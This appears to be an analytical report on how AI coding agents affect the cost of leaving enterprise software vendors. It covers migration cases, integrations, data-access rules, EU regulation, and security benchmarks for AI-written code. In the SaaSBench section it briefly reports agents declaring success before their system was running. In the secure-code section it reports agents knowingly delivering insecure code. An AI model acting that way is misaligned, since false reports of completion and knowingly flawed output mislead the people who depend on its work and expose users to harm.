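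Another Salesforce team, which handles 4.3 million alert notifications a day, had been tracking the migration of 1,200 alert policies in spreadsheets. Sheth and Jain report in *Building AI-Powered Migration Tools* that coding tools let the team build its migration tools in three days instead of four sprints, which are planning periods of typically two weeks each. The migration itself may have taken much longer.

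The largest example is older and comes from Amazon. ModernizeSpec, an anonymous online catalogue of modernisation projects, reports that Amazon's coding assistant upgraded more than 30,000 of the company's applications and saved an estimated 4,500 developer-years. The programs only moved to a newer version of the same language, so the rules for changing them were well defined. The catalogue lists no AI-assisted migration of a complete ERP system. Because the catalogue is anonymous, this is weak evidence that none exists, but McKinsey's account of cautious customers supports the same conclusion.

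In all three cases, one company controlled both the old system and the new one. None of these companies had to persuade a sales department to work differently or recover records from a vendor that was about to lose the account. The results are good evidence that agents speed up the technical steps, but weak evidence about the total cost of changing vendors. The Seattle Seawolves did leave a vendor, but the four months their engineers spent also included writing the new software.

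### Birmingham's move from SAP to Oracle

Switching vendors can become expensive, as it did for Birmingham City Council, one of Europe's largest local authorities. In 2018 the council announced that it would leave its SAP system, which Computer Weekly's *Birmingham City Council's Oracle implementation explained* describes as heavily customised. It chose Oracle Fusion, a cloud package for accounts, payroll and personnel, and budgeted £19.965 million.

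By November 2026, Birmingham City Council had spent £128.1 million on two attempts to move from SAP to Oracle, according to Novaknown's *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (2026). The Stack's *Cost of Birmingham's botched SAP to Oracle migration continues to balloon* reports that the council pays about £1.88 million a year for Oracle licences and cloud services. The move has therefore cost about 68 times the annual subscription.

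The council had meant to use Oracle's software as it came and change its own procedures to fit, but it customised the software instead. The first version went live in April 2022. A custom tool for matching the council's books to its bank statements did not work, and the external auditor later told councillors that nobody had tested four core parts of the system, including the main accounts and the bills the council pays. The council also blamed the poor data it had loaded. It could not produce accounts that an auditor could check, and staff corrected records by hand at a cost of £5.3 million.

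*The Story of Birmingham City Council's "Disastrous" ERP Rollout* (Stephen, 2023) reports that by July 2023 the council was running SAP and Oracle in parallel to keep its reporting up to date. Some suppliers were said to have been paid twice and others not at all. The council eventually started again, and the rebuilt system went live in August 2026. Data Center Dynamics reported that researchers at the University of Sheffield's Audit Reform Lab put the wider cost at £216.5 million by April 2026, a figure that Novaknown says includes lost savings and weaker tax collection.

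Agents would probably have helped with the data and the tests. An agent could have run thousands of trial payments overnight and shown that the bank tool was failing. But finding more faults might not have changed the decision to launch. Council officials received a "red" warning before the launch, which the steering committee approved without assessing the test results. The council's suppliers approved it too, and the auditor found that the council lacked the capacity to check their work.

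Birmingham is an extreme case. McKinsey says that 65 to 80 percent of large technology programmes exceed their budget or timetable, though probably few have done so by nearly as much. Even a small chance of such a failure adds to lock-in. If the 1,000-seat customer sees a 5 percent chance of losing $10 million in a failed move, the risk adds $500,000 to the cost of leaving, or about $14 per seat per month. If agents cut the cost of migration as in the table but left this risk unchanged, the premium would fall from $97 to $61. The platform could keep more of its premium if the customer were cautious.

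### Whether vendors can create new lock-in

Immerman and Rodriguez think switching costs are the moat most likely to change, and that the vendors most at risk are those with what a colleague calls "hostages, not customers". They expect purchasing departments to gain leverage in negotiations, which may weaken vendors' pricing power. They don't expect the industry as a whole to suffer, because they think customers will move to better vendors and buy more software.

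The essay comes from Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in start-ups the essay praises, including Hebbia and Decagon. These start-ups gain when customers can leave older vendors more easily. The essay gives no data showing that migration has become cheaper, but its reasoning about agents and migration work agrees with McKinsey's estimates and with what Salesforce's teams found on a small scale.

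The essay also describes a new kind of lock-in without calling it that. Immerman and Rodriguez argue that no newcomer could quickly match Harvey, an AI product for law firms, once Harvey has adapted to a firm's templates and a particular partner's preferences for memos. In Farrell and Klemperer's terms, the firm has made an investment that it would have to repeat with another seller. So the essay predicts lower switching costs for the older vendors' customers and higher ones for the start-ups' customers.

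Klotz thinks the established vendors will do the same. They already hold customers through proprietary data formats and workflows built around their products, and Klotz expects personalised features and vendor-specific assistants to raise switching costs further. Klotz gives no measurements for this either, and the two works cited for it date from 1999 and 2016, before such assistants existed.

AI can make migration cheaper while also creating new lock-in. If agents cut the 1,000-seat customer's migration cost by $1.29 million, the platform's AI features would have to add the same amount, or $1,290 a user, to make leaving as expensive as before. That is possible if the customer has built 43 agents with the vendor's tools and each would cost $30,000 to rebuild elsewhere. But much of each agent would be plain-language instructions, which another vendor's agent could help translate. The corrections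 that staff have made over several years would be harder to replace if the vendor doesn't let customers export them.

Few companies can have built that much on these features yet, because they are still new. For the next round of renewals, cheaper migration will probably weaken lock-in more than AI features strengthen it. Later rounds depend on what customers agree to now. Gartner advises buyers to offer spending on a vendor's AI features in return for better terms. This would get a buyer a lower price today but, if Klotz is right, higher switching costs when the contract ends. A buyer who follows this advice should ask for the right to export its agents' instructions and history in the same contract.

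## Data and connections held by large platforms

The usefulness of a right to export data depends on what the export contains. Suppose the 1,000-seat customer asks its CRM vendor for everything the vendor holds on one client, Harlow Foods. The file gives an address, a credit limit of $50,000, a status of "active" and the name of a salesperson. Any other CRM could load those fields in seconds. But the customer relies on much more information when it deals with Harlow, and most of it is stored outside that record.

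### What a system of record contains

A company that moves to a new system can lose the history of its records, because a standard import often loads only current values. Suppose a customer, Harlow, had a credit limit of $80,000 until finance cut it in March after two late payments. A salesperson who sees only today's limit may promise Harlow a large order on credit. To keep this history, the new system needs a place to store old values, with their dates and the names of the people who changed them.

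Permissions determine who can see and change each record. A regional manager may see only the clients in one region, and a contractor may see a client's phone number but not its profit margin. Administrators usually grant permissions one at a time, so a company may have hundreds after ten years. If the new system gets one wrong, someone will either lose access to records they need or be able to see records they shouldn't.

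An audit trail records who did what and when, in a form that the company's own staff can't alter. Unlike the change history, which colleagues use, it serves outsiders who may have reason to distrust the staff. Once the company has moved the trail to another system, an auditor has only the company's word that nobody edited the file on the way. The safest course is to keep the old system readable for some years, which adds a cost after the company has switched.

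The system also applies business rules, such as blocking new orders from any client with two overdue invoices unless the client is a public hospital. In *The Headless Firm*, a theoretical model of how AI agents change what firms do for themselves, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) argue that most company processes exist only implicitly, in sequences of clicks, undocumented exceptions and people's memories. An application's interfaces expose its data but not the steps people follow when they use it.

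Departments also share definitions. Sales may count a client as active if it ordered something in the past year, finance if it owes money, and support if it has paid for cover. The system of record sets a single definition, and bonuses, forecasts and reports all depend on it. Klein and Wieczorek describe how two programs can use the same field name with different meanings. This doesn't cause a crash, so somebody has to notice that a report shows 1,700 active clients where it used to show 2,000.

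Klotz uses a Gartner model that sorts applications by how fast they change. The core of a finance or personnel system belongs to the slowest layer, where long life and the need for audits have traditionally favoured buying software over building it. Extensions to a CRM belong to a faster layer, where building competes with buying. A slow-changing system has more time to accumulate rules and exceptions, which makes it harder to leave, but the customer can spread the cost of leaving over more years. For a customer with 1,000 seats, a $3 million move costs about $83 per seat per month over a three-year contract and about $17 over 15 years.

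### Data gravity

A large store of data also attracts software. Dave McCrory, who worked at the software company VMware, called this "data gravity" in a blog post that Harris's *The Cloud is shifting our Center of Gravity* dates to December 2010. He was explaining why Salesforce had just announced a hosted database called Database.com. McCrory compared data to a planet and wrote that as it accumulates, there is "a greater likelihood that additional Services and Applications will be attracted" to it (quoted in The State of Me, *An economic model for Data Gravity*, 2020).

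Developers put new programs next to existing data because a program there gets its answers sooner and can read more per second than one across a network. Those programs write data of their own, so the store grows. The State of Me adds that cloud companies charge fees for moving data out that are high relative to the price of storage, which pushes programs and data into the same cloud. McCrory later published a formula for data gravity and asked engineers to help check it, according to InfoQ's *Dave McCrory Unveils Initial Formula for Principle of Data Gravity* (2012).

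Moving the data costs little for most customer systems. If the 1,000-seat customer's records and attachments take up 500 gigabytes, and moving them out costs 9 cents a gigabyte, the bill is $45. The copy takes a little over an hour on a one-gigabit line. At the same price and line speed, an airline with five million gigabytes of sensor readings would pay $450,000 and wait more than a year. A CRM is therefore hard to leave mainly because of the programs that read and write its records, not the amount of data it holds.

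Cheaper code probably ties a firm more closely to its CRM at first. A firm that writes twenty tools like RunLLM's dashboard has twenty more programs connected to its CRM. But if agents wrote each tool in an hour, they can probably also connect it to a different CRM. Connections that the firm built by hand ten years ago, and that nobody now understands, will keep it on its current CRM much longer.

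### A deal that touches six systems

An integration is a connection through which two systems exchange data or trigger actions. Integrations differ in depth. A mailing tool that copies new contacts from the CRM each night has a shallow integration. If one night's copy fails, the next night's copy includes the missed contacts.

Suppose a salesperson marks a $40,000 order from a customer, Harlow, as won. The CRM checks with the finance system whether the order exceeds Harlow's credit limit. If it doesn't, the CRM creates an order in the ERP system, with the price, discount and tax region, and stores the order number it receives. The commission program reads the closing date and the salesperson's name. The support system opens a contract with a four-hour response time, and the warehouse reserves stock. If Harlow cancels the next day, the systems have to reverse all of these steps.

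To replace the CRM, the customer must reproduce the timing and error handling of each connection as well as the data that passes through it. When the ERP system took too long to answer, the old CRM may have waited and checked whether the order existed before sending it again. A new connection that resends the order without checking can cause it to be shipped to Harlow twice.

### Why forty connections are harder to move than two

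If a team rebuilds each connection correctly 98 percent of the time, and the connections succeed or fail independently, a customer replacing a niche tool with two connections has a 96 percent chance (0.98²) of rebuilding both correctly. For a platform with 40 connections, the chance of rebuilding all of them correctly falls to 45 percent (0.98⁴⁰), because there are many more connections that could fail.

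Agents can reduce failures by testing each connection against the old system and repairing the ones that fail. If they find and fix a share f of the faults, the failure rate per connection drops from 2 percent to 2 × (1 − f) percent.

| Share of faults that agents find and fix | Clean move, 2 connections | Clean move, 40 connections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 45% |
| 50% | 98% | 67% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 92% |
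| 99% | Almost 100% | 99% |

Agents would have to find and fix about 95 percent of the faults to make moving the platform as safe as moving the niche tool was with no testing. That seems achievable for faults that produce an error message. Differences in meaning, such as the two definitions of "active", are harder because both systems run without an error but a number is wrong.

Suppose three quarters of faults are loud and agents fix 99 percent of them, while the rest are silent and agents fix only 30 percent. The platform then moves cleanly 86 percent of the time, and 96 percent of the remaining faults are silent. Better coding would hardly raise the 86 percent. The customer would need people who know what the numbers should be, and time to compare a month or a quarter of reports.

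The result also depends on the assumption that connections fail independently. If the 40 connections fall into four groups of ten, and each group depends on one shared definition, the connections in a group succeed or fail together. The chance of a clean move is then 0.98⁴, or 92 percent, even without repairs. The expected number of broken connections is still 0.8, but they break ten at a time. A customer with good shared definitions therefore has a small chance of ten or more connections breaking at once, while a customer with 40 unrelated connections will more often have one or two to fix, which is much easier to plan for.

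The 98 percent figure is invented. The most relevant measurement of agents on systems with many components covers a different task, building such a system from scratch.

### Business systems built from scratch

For *SaaSBench* (2026), Ren, Zou and colleagues chose one open-source product for each of 30 types of business software, including a CRM, an accounting program and a system for medical records. For each product, they wrote a specification, on average 4,363 lines long, and a file of answers to points it left unclear. An AI agent received both, plus an empty folder and a running database. It had three hours and up to 500 steps to build and start the whole system, without human help or copying existing code.

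The test program then ran 5,370 checks across the 30 systems, running each check after the ones it depended on. If the agent's system didn't let an administrator log in, the test program skipped every check that needed an administrator and scored those checks zero. The researchers confirmed that each task was possible by running the same checks on the original product.

The best combination of model and coding tool, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, scored 20.7 out of 100. Across eight models, the average was 11.6 in Claude Code and 9.3 in OpenHands, an open-source alternative. Commerce and finance software, where orders, invoices and balances have to agree, was among the hardest areas. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 15.7 there in Claude Code, and no other model reached 7.

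Ren and colleagues then examined how far two of the agents had got in 480 pieces of work.

| State of the system | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Never ran reliably | 63.5% |
| Answered requests, but its foundations were incomplete | 32.1% |
| Ran, but lacked much of the business logic | 3.8% |
| Worked except for one weak area | 0.6% |
| Complete | None |

The agents typically failed during set-up. Packages conflicted, a service had the wrong settings, a script that sets up the database tables failed halfway, or the agent declared success before the system was running. Agents rarely got far enough for the difficulty of the business logic to matter.

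The scores are low partly because one early failure makes everything that depends on it fail too, just as one bad definition can break ten connections. A score of 20 therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of each product worked. Agents do far better on Vibe Code Bench, where the specifications are short.

Many agents also stopped early. In OpenHands, GPT-5.4 quit after 36 steps and about seven minutes of its three hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 used half an hour on average. An employee would have told them to start the program again and read the error message. But MiniMax M2.7 took 279 steps and scored lower than GPT-5.4, so persistence alone wasn't enough. Ren and colleagues expect the same tools to score higher when a person steers them. The models also date from spring 2026, so agents available in December are probably better.

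*SaaSBench* is fairly strong evidence that, in early 2026, a company could not give an agent a long specification and get back a replacement for its finance system. It is weaker evidence about moving from one commercial platform to another, because the new vendor's system already runs and the customer skips the stage where most attempts in the benchmark failed. The customer still has to connect the new system to live systems that other people own, which the benchmark doesn't test.

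### A shared standard for connections

Klein and Wieczorek are much more optimistic about agents and integration. If each of 12 programs connects directly to all the others, a company maintains 66 connections. If each program connects once to a shared protocol, a common set of rules for exchanging requests, the company maintains 12. Adding a thirteenth program takes 12 new connections in the first case and one in the second. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, is a shared protocol that AI agents can use to call other programs.

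Earlier attempts at a shared layer disappointed. Enterprise service buses passed messages between programs through a central exchange that translated them into a rigid common format, and the translations broke whenever a program at either end changed. Klein and Wieczorek think language models can avoid this because they match fields by meaning and can rewrite a connector when something changes.

That leaves the cost of checking the results, which decides whether the arrangement works. For a task that involves k programs, their model gives:

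Cost of checking = b × k^γ + d × q × k²

The first term covers checks that a company can reuse, such as whether an address is valid. The exponent γ is below 1, so these checks grow more slowly than the number of programs. The second term covers checks that several programs agree with one another, and q is the fraction of them that must agree. The square appears because each program may need comparing with every other. With b and d set to 1 and γ to 0.5, the costs are:

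| Share of programs that must agree (q) | 4 programs | 16 programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 132 |

Drafting a sales email from Harlow's record is close to the top row, since nothing else has to agree with the email. Closing the $40,000 order is close to the bottom row, because credit, stock, tax and commission must all match. Klein and Wieczorek therefore limit their prediction to work that mostly reads data or makes changes that staff can undo. In their example, a CRM remains the system of record, while the agents that add contact details, draft messages and sort support tickets become interchangeable. They expect little change for core ledgers and list system-of-record lock-in among the problems agents don't solve. But they suggest agents could revive older plans to keep a company's main data in open formats outside any single application.

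A large platform already does some of what the shared protocol would do. Connecting 40 programs to one CRM takes 40 connections, whereas connecting all 41 to each other would take 820. Unlike the protocol, the platform belongs to a vendor. If the 40 programs connected through an open standard, the customer could replace the CRM by connecting the new one once, without changing the other programs, as long as the new CRM defined terms such as "active" in the same way. Open standards therefore threaten the advantage a platform gets from its connections more than the advantage it gets from its definitions.

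Nobody has tested the model. It predicts that adding a program to a mature system of this kind takes about the same effort no matter how many programs it already has. A company could check this using its engineers' time records. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds software for this market.

Their optimism and the *SaaSBench* results are compatible. Connecting one documented program through a standard protocol is a short task with a clear test of success, and agents do well on such tasks. Building a whole system is a long chain of these tasks, and a few early errors ruin the result. Moving a customer between platforms falls between the two in difficulty, and how hard it is depends partly on how many of the customer's connections already use a standard.

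### People and add-ons around the platform

Large customers of a platform employ administrators to add users, change approval rules and build reports, and hire consultants for bigger changes. These people often know things that the platform's interfaces don't expose, such as why public hospitals have an exception. If they leave while the customer is moving to another product, the customer may lose the only record of its own rules.

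Administrators also have a personal stake in the platform. If an employer left Salesforce, an administrator's ten years of experience and several Salesforce certificates would lose much of their value. An AI agent can learn the new product's settings from its documentation in minutes, but that may make the administrator less keen to switch. Consultants have mixed interests, because they earn money both from maintaining the old system and from moving customers to a new one.

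Add-on marketplaces also make it harder for customers to leave. Salesforce opened its marketplace, AppExchange, in 2006, and other companies sell programs there that run inside Salesforce or connect to it. Suppose the 1,000-seat customer uses 12 add-ons, each costing $15,000 a year, with six months left on the average contract. Leaving would waste $90,000 in remaining fees. If three add-ons have no equivalent on the new platform and cost $40,000 each to replace, that adds $120,000. If three administrators, each costing $120,000 a year, need four months to become as skilled on the new system as they were on the old one, the lost time is worth another $120,000. The total is $330,000, about a tenth of the $3 million estimate for the move itself.

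Coding agents reduce some of the costs of switching platforms. Add-on makers can adapt their products to a second platform more cheaply, which gives customers of both platforms more freedom to switch. Customers can also write their own replacements for small add-ons. For a small firm such as Greenleaf, the cost of administrators and consultants can be a reason to leave a platform.

### Vendors control the interface

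An outside agent can work with a platform's data only through interfaces that the vendor controls. The vendor can limit how much data the agent reads, charge for access, or forbid certain uses in its terms.

On 29 May 2025, Slack, which belongs to Salesforce, banned bulk export of Slack data through its APIs and the use of that data to train language models. It also limited new commercial apps outside its marketplace to one request a minute for reading conversations, with at most 15 messages per request. Programs that customers write for their own use could still make at least 50 requests a minute, with up to 1,000 messages each. At those rates, an outside search product would need 463 days to read 10 million messages, while a customer's own program would need a little over three hours.

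Slack's limits protect it far more from rival vendors than from its own customers. A company that wants an AI assistant to search all its old Slack conversations may find it easier to build one than to buy one. This conflicts with the idea that large platforms are safe from home-made software, although the company still has to stay with Slack to use the assistant.

Access charges could also recover revenue that a platform loses when agents replace seats. Suppose an outside agent handles 50,000 support requests a month for the 1,000-seat customer and reads 40 records for each, or two million reads in total. The customer drops 200 seats at $150 a month each, which saves it $30,000 a month. The platform would recover all of that by charging 1.5 cents per read, or a third of it by charging half a cent.

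Vendors have good reasons for some limits on data access. Bulk reading slows down servers that other customers share. The platform's permissions also don't apply to a copy of the data held elsewhere, so an outside assistant might show an employee messages from a private channel they aren't allowed to read. In August 2025, attackers used credentials stolen from Drift, a sales chat product, to copy data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. A rule that improves security and also hampers a competitor is hard to judge from outside, but one useful test is whether the vendor's own AI products have to follow it.

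Celonis, a German software company, took such a dispute to court in March 2025, when it sued SAP in federal court in California. Celonis sells process mining software, which uses the event logs of business systems to reconstruct how work actually flows through a company. It alleged that SAP used its control of customers' ERP systems to make it difficult and expensive for them to share their own data with outside firms, to the benefit of SAP's competing product, Signavio. A customer also needs these logs to rebuild its unwritten rules in another system, so a vendor that restricts access to them makes its own product harder to leave, whether or not that is the purpose.

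Germany's cartel office decided in July 2026 not to open abuse proceedings against SAP over claims that the company obstructed access to data, according to the Dow Jones report *Bundeskartellamt sieht von Missbrauchsverfahren gegen SAP ab* (2026). The decision does not affect the California lawsuit, and it is not a finding that the practice is lawful.

In the same month, the European Commission closed a separate case about maintenance and support for SAP systems that customers run in their own data centres. SAP avoided a fine by promising to let those customers move more easily to rival maintenance firms or cancel their contracts, and to drop the fee for coming back, as trend.at's *SAP wendet EU-Kartellstrafe durch Zugeständnisse ab* (2026) reports. The Commission made the commitments legally binding, according to Netzwoche's *EU verpflichtet SAP zu flexibleren Supportregeln* (2026). The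 commitments make it cheaper to keep SAP software without buying SAP's support, so a customer could postpone a move to the cloud or pay less for the old system while it builds or installs a new one. They don't give outside agents any new access to data.

### The right to leave under the EU Data Act

The European Union's Data Act, Regulation 2023/2854, has applied since 12 September 2025 and gives customers of cloud services, including SaaS, a legal right to switch. Several of its terms directly affect the costs of leaving a platform.

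- The vendor can't require more than two months' notice.
- It must then complete the switch within 30 days. If that is technically unfeasible, it can take up to seven months, and the customer may also extend the period once.
- The customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.
- The vendor may charge no more than its own costs for the switch, and from 12 January 2027 it may charge nothing.

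The Act covers the customer's data, the metadata created by its use of the service, and settings such as access rights, but not the vendor's trade secrets. A SaaS vendor has to provide open interfaces free of charge and export the data in a common machine-readable format. Only providers of basic infrastructure, such as rented servers, have to help the customer reach equivalent functions at the new provider. Harlow's record, its old credit limits and the list of people who may see them should therefore be exportable from the old CRM, but the Act doesn't require the vendor to make the overdue-invoice rule work in the new one.

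The Act also still allows early termination penalties, though vendors must disclose them before the customer signs. In November 2025 the Commission proposed lighter rules for customised services under older contracts, which would exempt some of the arrangements that are hardest to leave.

Exporting the records accounted for $200,000 of the $3 million move described earlier. The Act affects this cost most, so on its own it changes little for this customer. It matters more when customers use AI agents to move, because an agent can map fields and rebuild rules only if it can read the old system thoroughly, and the Act makes it harder for a vendor to prevent that. A small vendor's customers gain less because they had little data to move.

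## Security, compliance and responsibility for failures

An open interface for exporting data is safe only if the vendor can distinguish a customer who is leaving from someone trying to steal the data. Subscribers also pay for this security work and for other things that don't appear on a feature list.

### What a subscription covers besides functions

*The Hidden Moat* (Kirkpatrick, 2026), a note for the research firm Futurum, argues that subscribers are mainly paying somebody else to handle patching, uptime, compliance updates and the servers needed for growth.

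The vendor of the 40-seat niche tool updates the tool's open-source packages when someone finds a security hole, and pays outsiders to try to break in. It may also pay an auditor to check several months of records. The auditor checks, for example, whether the vendor closes the accounts of staff who leave and whether its backups work. The vendor gives the resulting document, often a SOC 2 report, to any customer that asks, and the customer can pass it on to its own auditor.

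A software-as-a-service contract may promise 99.9 percent uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, with a partial refund if the vendor misses the target. The vendor's support staff respond when the tool breaks. The contract also names a company that owes the customer money if a failure does damage.

### Sharing the cost among customers

Suppose security and audit work costs $200,000 a year regardless of the number of customers. The last column compares each customer's share of that cost with the $12,000 a year that the 40-seat customer pays for its tool.

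| | Customers | Cost per customer | Share of a $12,000 subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vendor | 2,000 | $100 | 0.8% |
| Small vendor | 200 | $1,000 | 8.3% |
| Firm building alone | 1 | $200,000 | 1,667% |

In the earlier comparison, building saved the 40-seat customer $9,600 over three years, or $3,200 a year, which would pay for 1.6 percent of this work.

The large vendor's cost advantage over the small one is $900 a year per customer, or $1.88 per seat per month on a 40-seat account. A small vendor charging $25 a seat can probably absorb that, but a vendor with 200 individual subscribers at $108 a year can't, because its entire revenue is $21,600. Large vendors usually spend more in total, since they sell in more countries and to stricter buyers, but a $600,000 bill spread over 2,000 customers is $300 each.

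As code gets cheaper, security and audit work becomes a larger share of a new rival's costs. The $200,000 for this work is a quarter of a vendor's fixed costs when development costs $600,000, and 77 percent if agents cut development to $60,000. With security and audit costs included, the niche of 25,000 subscribers that had room for six sellers at $28 has room for only three, at $44. Small vendors that already have their audit reports therefore keep some protection from newcomers, as long as their customers ask for such reports, which buyers of a $9-a-month screen recorder mostly don't.

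### An audit of 200 AI-built applications

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) measures most directly what happens without this work. The researchers searched GitHub for traces left by two AI tools, Claude Code and Lovable, and kept 9,041 applications in which AI had written at least 90 percent of the code. They then drew a random sample of 200 from the 984 that were web applications running on public sites. AI auditors produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. After merging duplicates and discarding flaws that no attacker could use, two of the researchers checked the rest by hand and confirmed 1,186.

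They found at least one flaw in 182 of the 200 applications (91 percent), and the typical flawed application had six. They rated 66 percent of the flaws high or critical. The most common kind, present in 64 percent of applications, was a failure to check whether a user is allowed to see or change something. In one application, the login code contained a note to add password checking later, but nobody had added it, so anyone could log in by typing a registered email address.

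Applications with fewer than 5,000 lines of code averaged 2.1 flaws, compared with 12.4 in those with more than 20,000. But the smaller applications had almost four times as many flaws per line of code.

The 91 percent comes from open-source projects on the public internet, where attackers can reach them more easily than a dashboard behind a company login, so it is not a rate for companies' internal tools. Deng and colleagues also didn't run the same audit on applications written by people, so their study can't show how much worse the AI-built ones are.

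### Rules that nobody wrote down

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on tasks made from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability yields three tasks: filling in a function, writing a whole file, and rebuilding a larger part of the program. The instructions describe what the software should do but never mention security. Hidden tests then check whether the code works and try to attack it.

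Six agents produced working code on 74 to 91 percent of the 450 tasks set by Wu and colleagues. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on 25.1 percent of them. The researchers favoured difficult tasks, and earlier code had already gone wrong on every one, so the figure doesn't mean three quarters of ordinary AI-written code is unsafe.

Agents' success varied by kind of flaw, which matters to a company thinking of building its own software. They succeeded 34 percent of the time on memory errors, which a careful programmer avoids by habit, but only 0.7 percent of the time when the defence was to withhold certain data. A business tool has many rules of that sort, such as which client details a contractor may see, and someone has to tell the agent about them. A vendor that has sold to many similar firms has probably met most of these rules already.

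AI models tend to write more secure code when asked to. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence requesting secure code, the share of tasks that GPT-5.6-Sol completed securely rose from 24.7 to 46.2 percent. Two other models gained 16 to 17 percentage points, and a fourth gained one. Deng and colleagues reran 70 of the tasks that had produced flaws, using different prompts and tools. The flaw came back in 25.7 percent of runs with a short, plain prompt and in 11.0 percent when the prompt also asked for code "ready for production". A publicly available set of security instructions worked almost as well.

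A long, technically detailed prompt raised the rate to 45.7 percent, apparently because the agent followed it too literally. In a fifth of the runs where the flaw returned, the agent acknowledged the risk but still delivered the insecure code.

### How far newer models have improved

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, collected 186 feature requests that human programmers had implemented with vulnerable code. Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57 percent of them but secure code for only 11.8 percent. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* extends this set to 200 tasks and tells agents to follow good security practice. Two later Endor Labs posts by Compagna (2026), *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* and one on GPT-6 Astra, add the September results.

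| Tested in 2026 | Coding tool and model | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% |
| April | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| September | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| September | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% |

The secure share rose about sixfold between the first and last rows, but 57 percent of Fable 5.1's working solutions still contained the flaw. The scores exclude solutions that a model seems to have memorized from its training data, which makes a large difference for some models. Claude Opus 5 scores 32.4 percent without these solutions and 46.4 percent with them.

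Veracode, which sells security testing, found almost no improvement in the security of AI-generated code between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it gave 80 coding tasks to more than 100 models and found flaws in 45 percent of cases, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) puts the rate at 44 percent. These results are compatible with the table, because Veracode averages over many models while the table shows some of the strongest. In Veracode's tests the best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68 percent of the time, and more than half of the models passed only 50 to 53 percent. A company that picks its coding agent carefully can therefore expect better results than the average, but it still has to check the code.

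Reviewing AI-written code now costs more than generating it. Fable 5.1's run cost $672 in model fees. In *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, Haynes (2026) estimates the cost of human review for the same run at roughly $7,800, nearly twelve times as much, because reviewers have to read every solution to tell which are secure. Endor sells tools for this problem, but the reasoning applies to anyone who has to approve the code.

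### Business tools left open to the public

In May 2026 the Israeli security firm RedAccess said it had found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other assets made with four popular building and hosting tools. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive company data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). Axios checked several itself, including one that displayed a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and another that displayed a British cabinet supplier's complete customer-service conversations. RedAccess said some of the tools made apps public unless their creators changed a setting.

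The companies behind the tools objected that RedAccess had not given them the addresses they needed to investigate, and that a public app is not evidence of a breach. These are fair criticisms of the large count, but they don't explain the cases Axios verified, some of which went offline after the companies concerned learned of them.

widal, in *Vibe Coding doesn't democratize software engineering*, retells a worse case that the Swiss developer Tobias Brunner made public. Someone had built a patient management system with a coding agent, loaded all the patient data and put it online. The access checks ran only in the visitor's browser, where anyone can bypass them. Within 30 minutes Brunner could read and change every record.

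### Duties under DORA and NIS2

A firm that builds its own tool cannot pass responsibility for the tool's failures to anyone else. Klotz notes that AI providers disclaim responsibility for the code their models write, and that a firm's officers may face legal liability if a failure breaks the law. An agent can help check whether a tool complies with a regulation, but the firm remains responsible for the result.

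The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Firms must report major incidents to their regulator, and all but the smallest must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. The detailed rules also apply, in proportion to the risk, to programs built by employees outside the IT department.

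The NIS2 directive covers sectors such as energy, transport and health, and mostly applies to organisations with at least 50 employees. These organisations need secure procedures for buying, developing and maintaining their systems. After a significant incident, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Managers must approve the security measures, and national law can make them liable for breaches of these rules.

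Suppose an appointment tool that a hospital built itself starts showing patients each other's bookings on a Saturday. If a vendor had supplied the tool, its engineers would look for the cause while the hospital wrote its warning. Instead, the hospital has to find someone who can read the logs and understand code written by an agent, which may take most of the 24 hours if the employee who built the tool has left.

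Klotz says these laws impose certification requirements that established vendors have spent years satisfying. This is one reason for the advice to buy regulated applications. However, neither law requires firms in general to use certified software, although NIS2 lets member states require it for particular products.

Under DORA, a bank also remains fully responsible for its duties when a supplier runs its software. It has to keep a register of its technology suppliers and write audit and exit rights into important contracts. A bank that writes its own program avoids some of that paperwork, though not for the cloud service that hosts it. A bank that buys from a vendor is mostly paying for finished work and for evidence it can show the regulator.

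### What a vendor's responsibility is worth

Vendors have breaches too, as the theft of Salesforce customers' data through Drift showed. A break-in at a vendor can expose all its customers at once, whereas a flaw in a home-made tool exposes one firm. Vendors also use the same AI coding agents to write their products. Veracode estimates that AI writes about half of the code in organisations that have adopted AI coding tools.

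Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees, which would be $12,000 for the 40-seat customer. If a leak cost the customer $150,000, it would bear at least $138,000 itself. A refund of 10 percent of one month's fee for missed uptime would be only $100. The vendor's fear of losing 2,000 renewals probably protects the customer better than the compensation clause does. That also favours large vendors, because a small vendor close to failing has less to lose.

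### Agents as security staff

Agents can take over some of the work behind the $200,000. Figma, which makes design software, uses them to review every proposed change to its code, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. The agents caught 75.8 percent of 66 real flaws that human reviewers and scanning programs had missed. At first, 15 percent of their warnings were right. Engineers raised that to 80 percent by labelling eight weeks of false alarms by hand.

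Agents do worse when they have to repair what they find. On *SecProbe* (2026), a set of 353 such tasks, no combination of model and tool fully solved more than 30 percent. Using several models helps because they miss different things. In tests by Wu and colleagues, at least one of six agents wrote secure code on 44 percent of tasks, while the best single agent did so on 25 percent.

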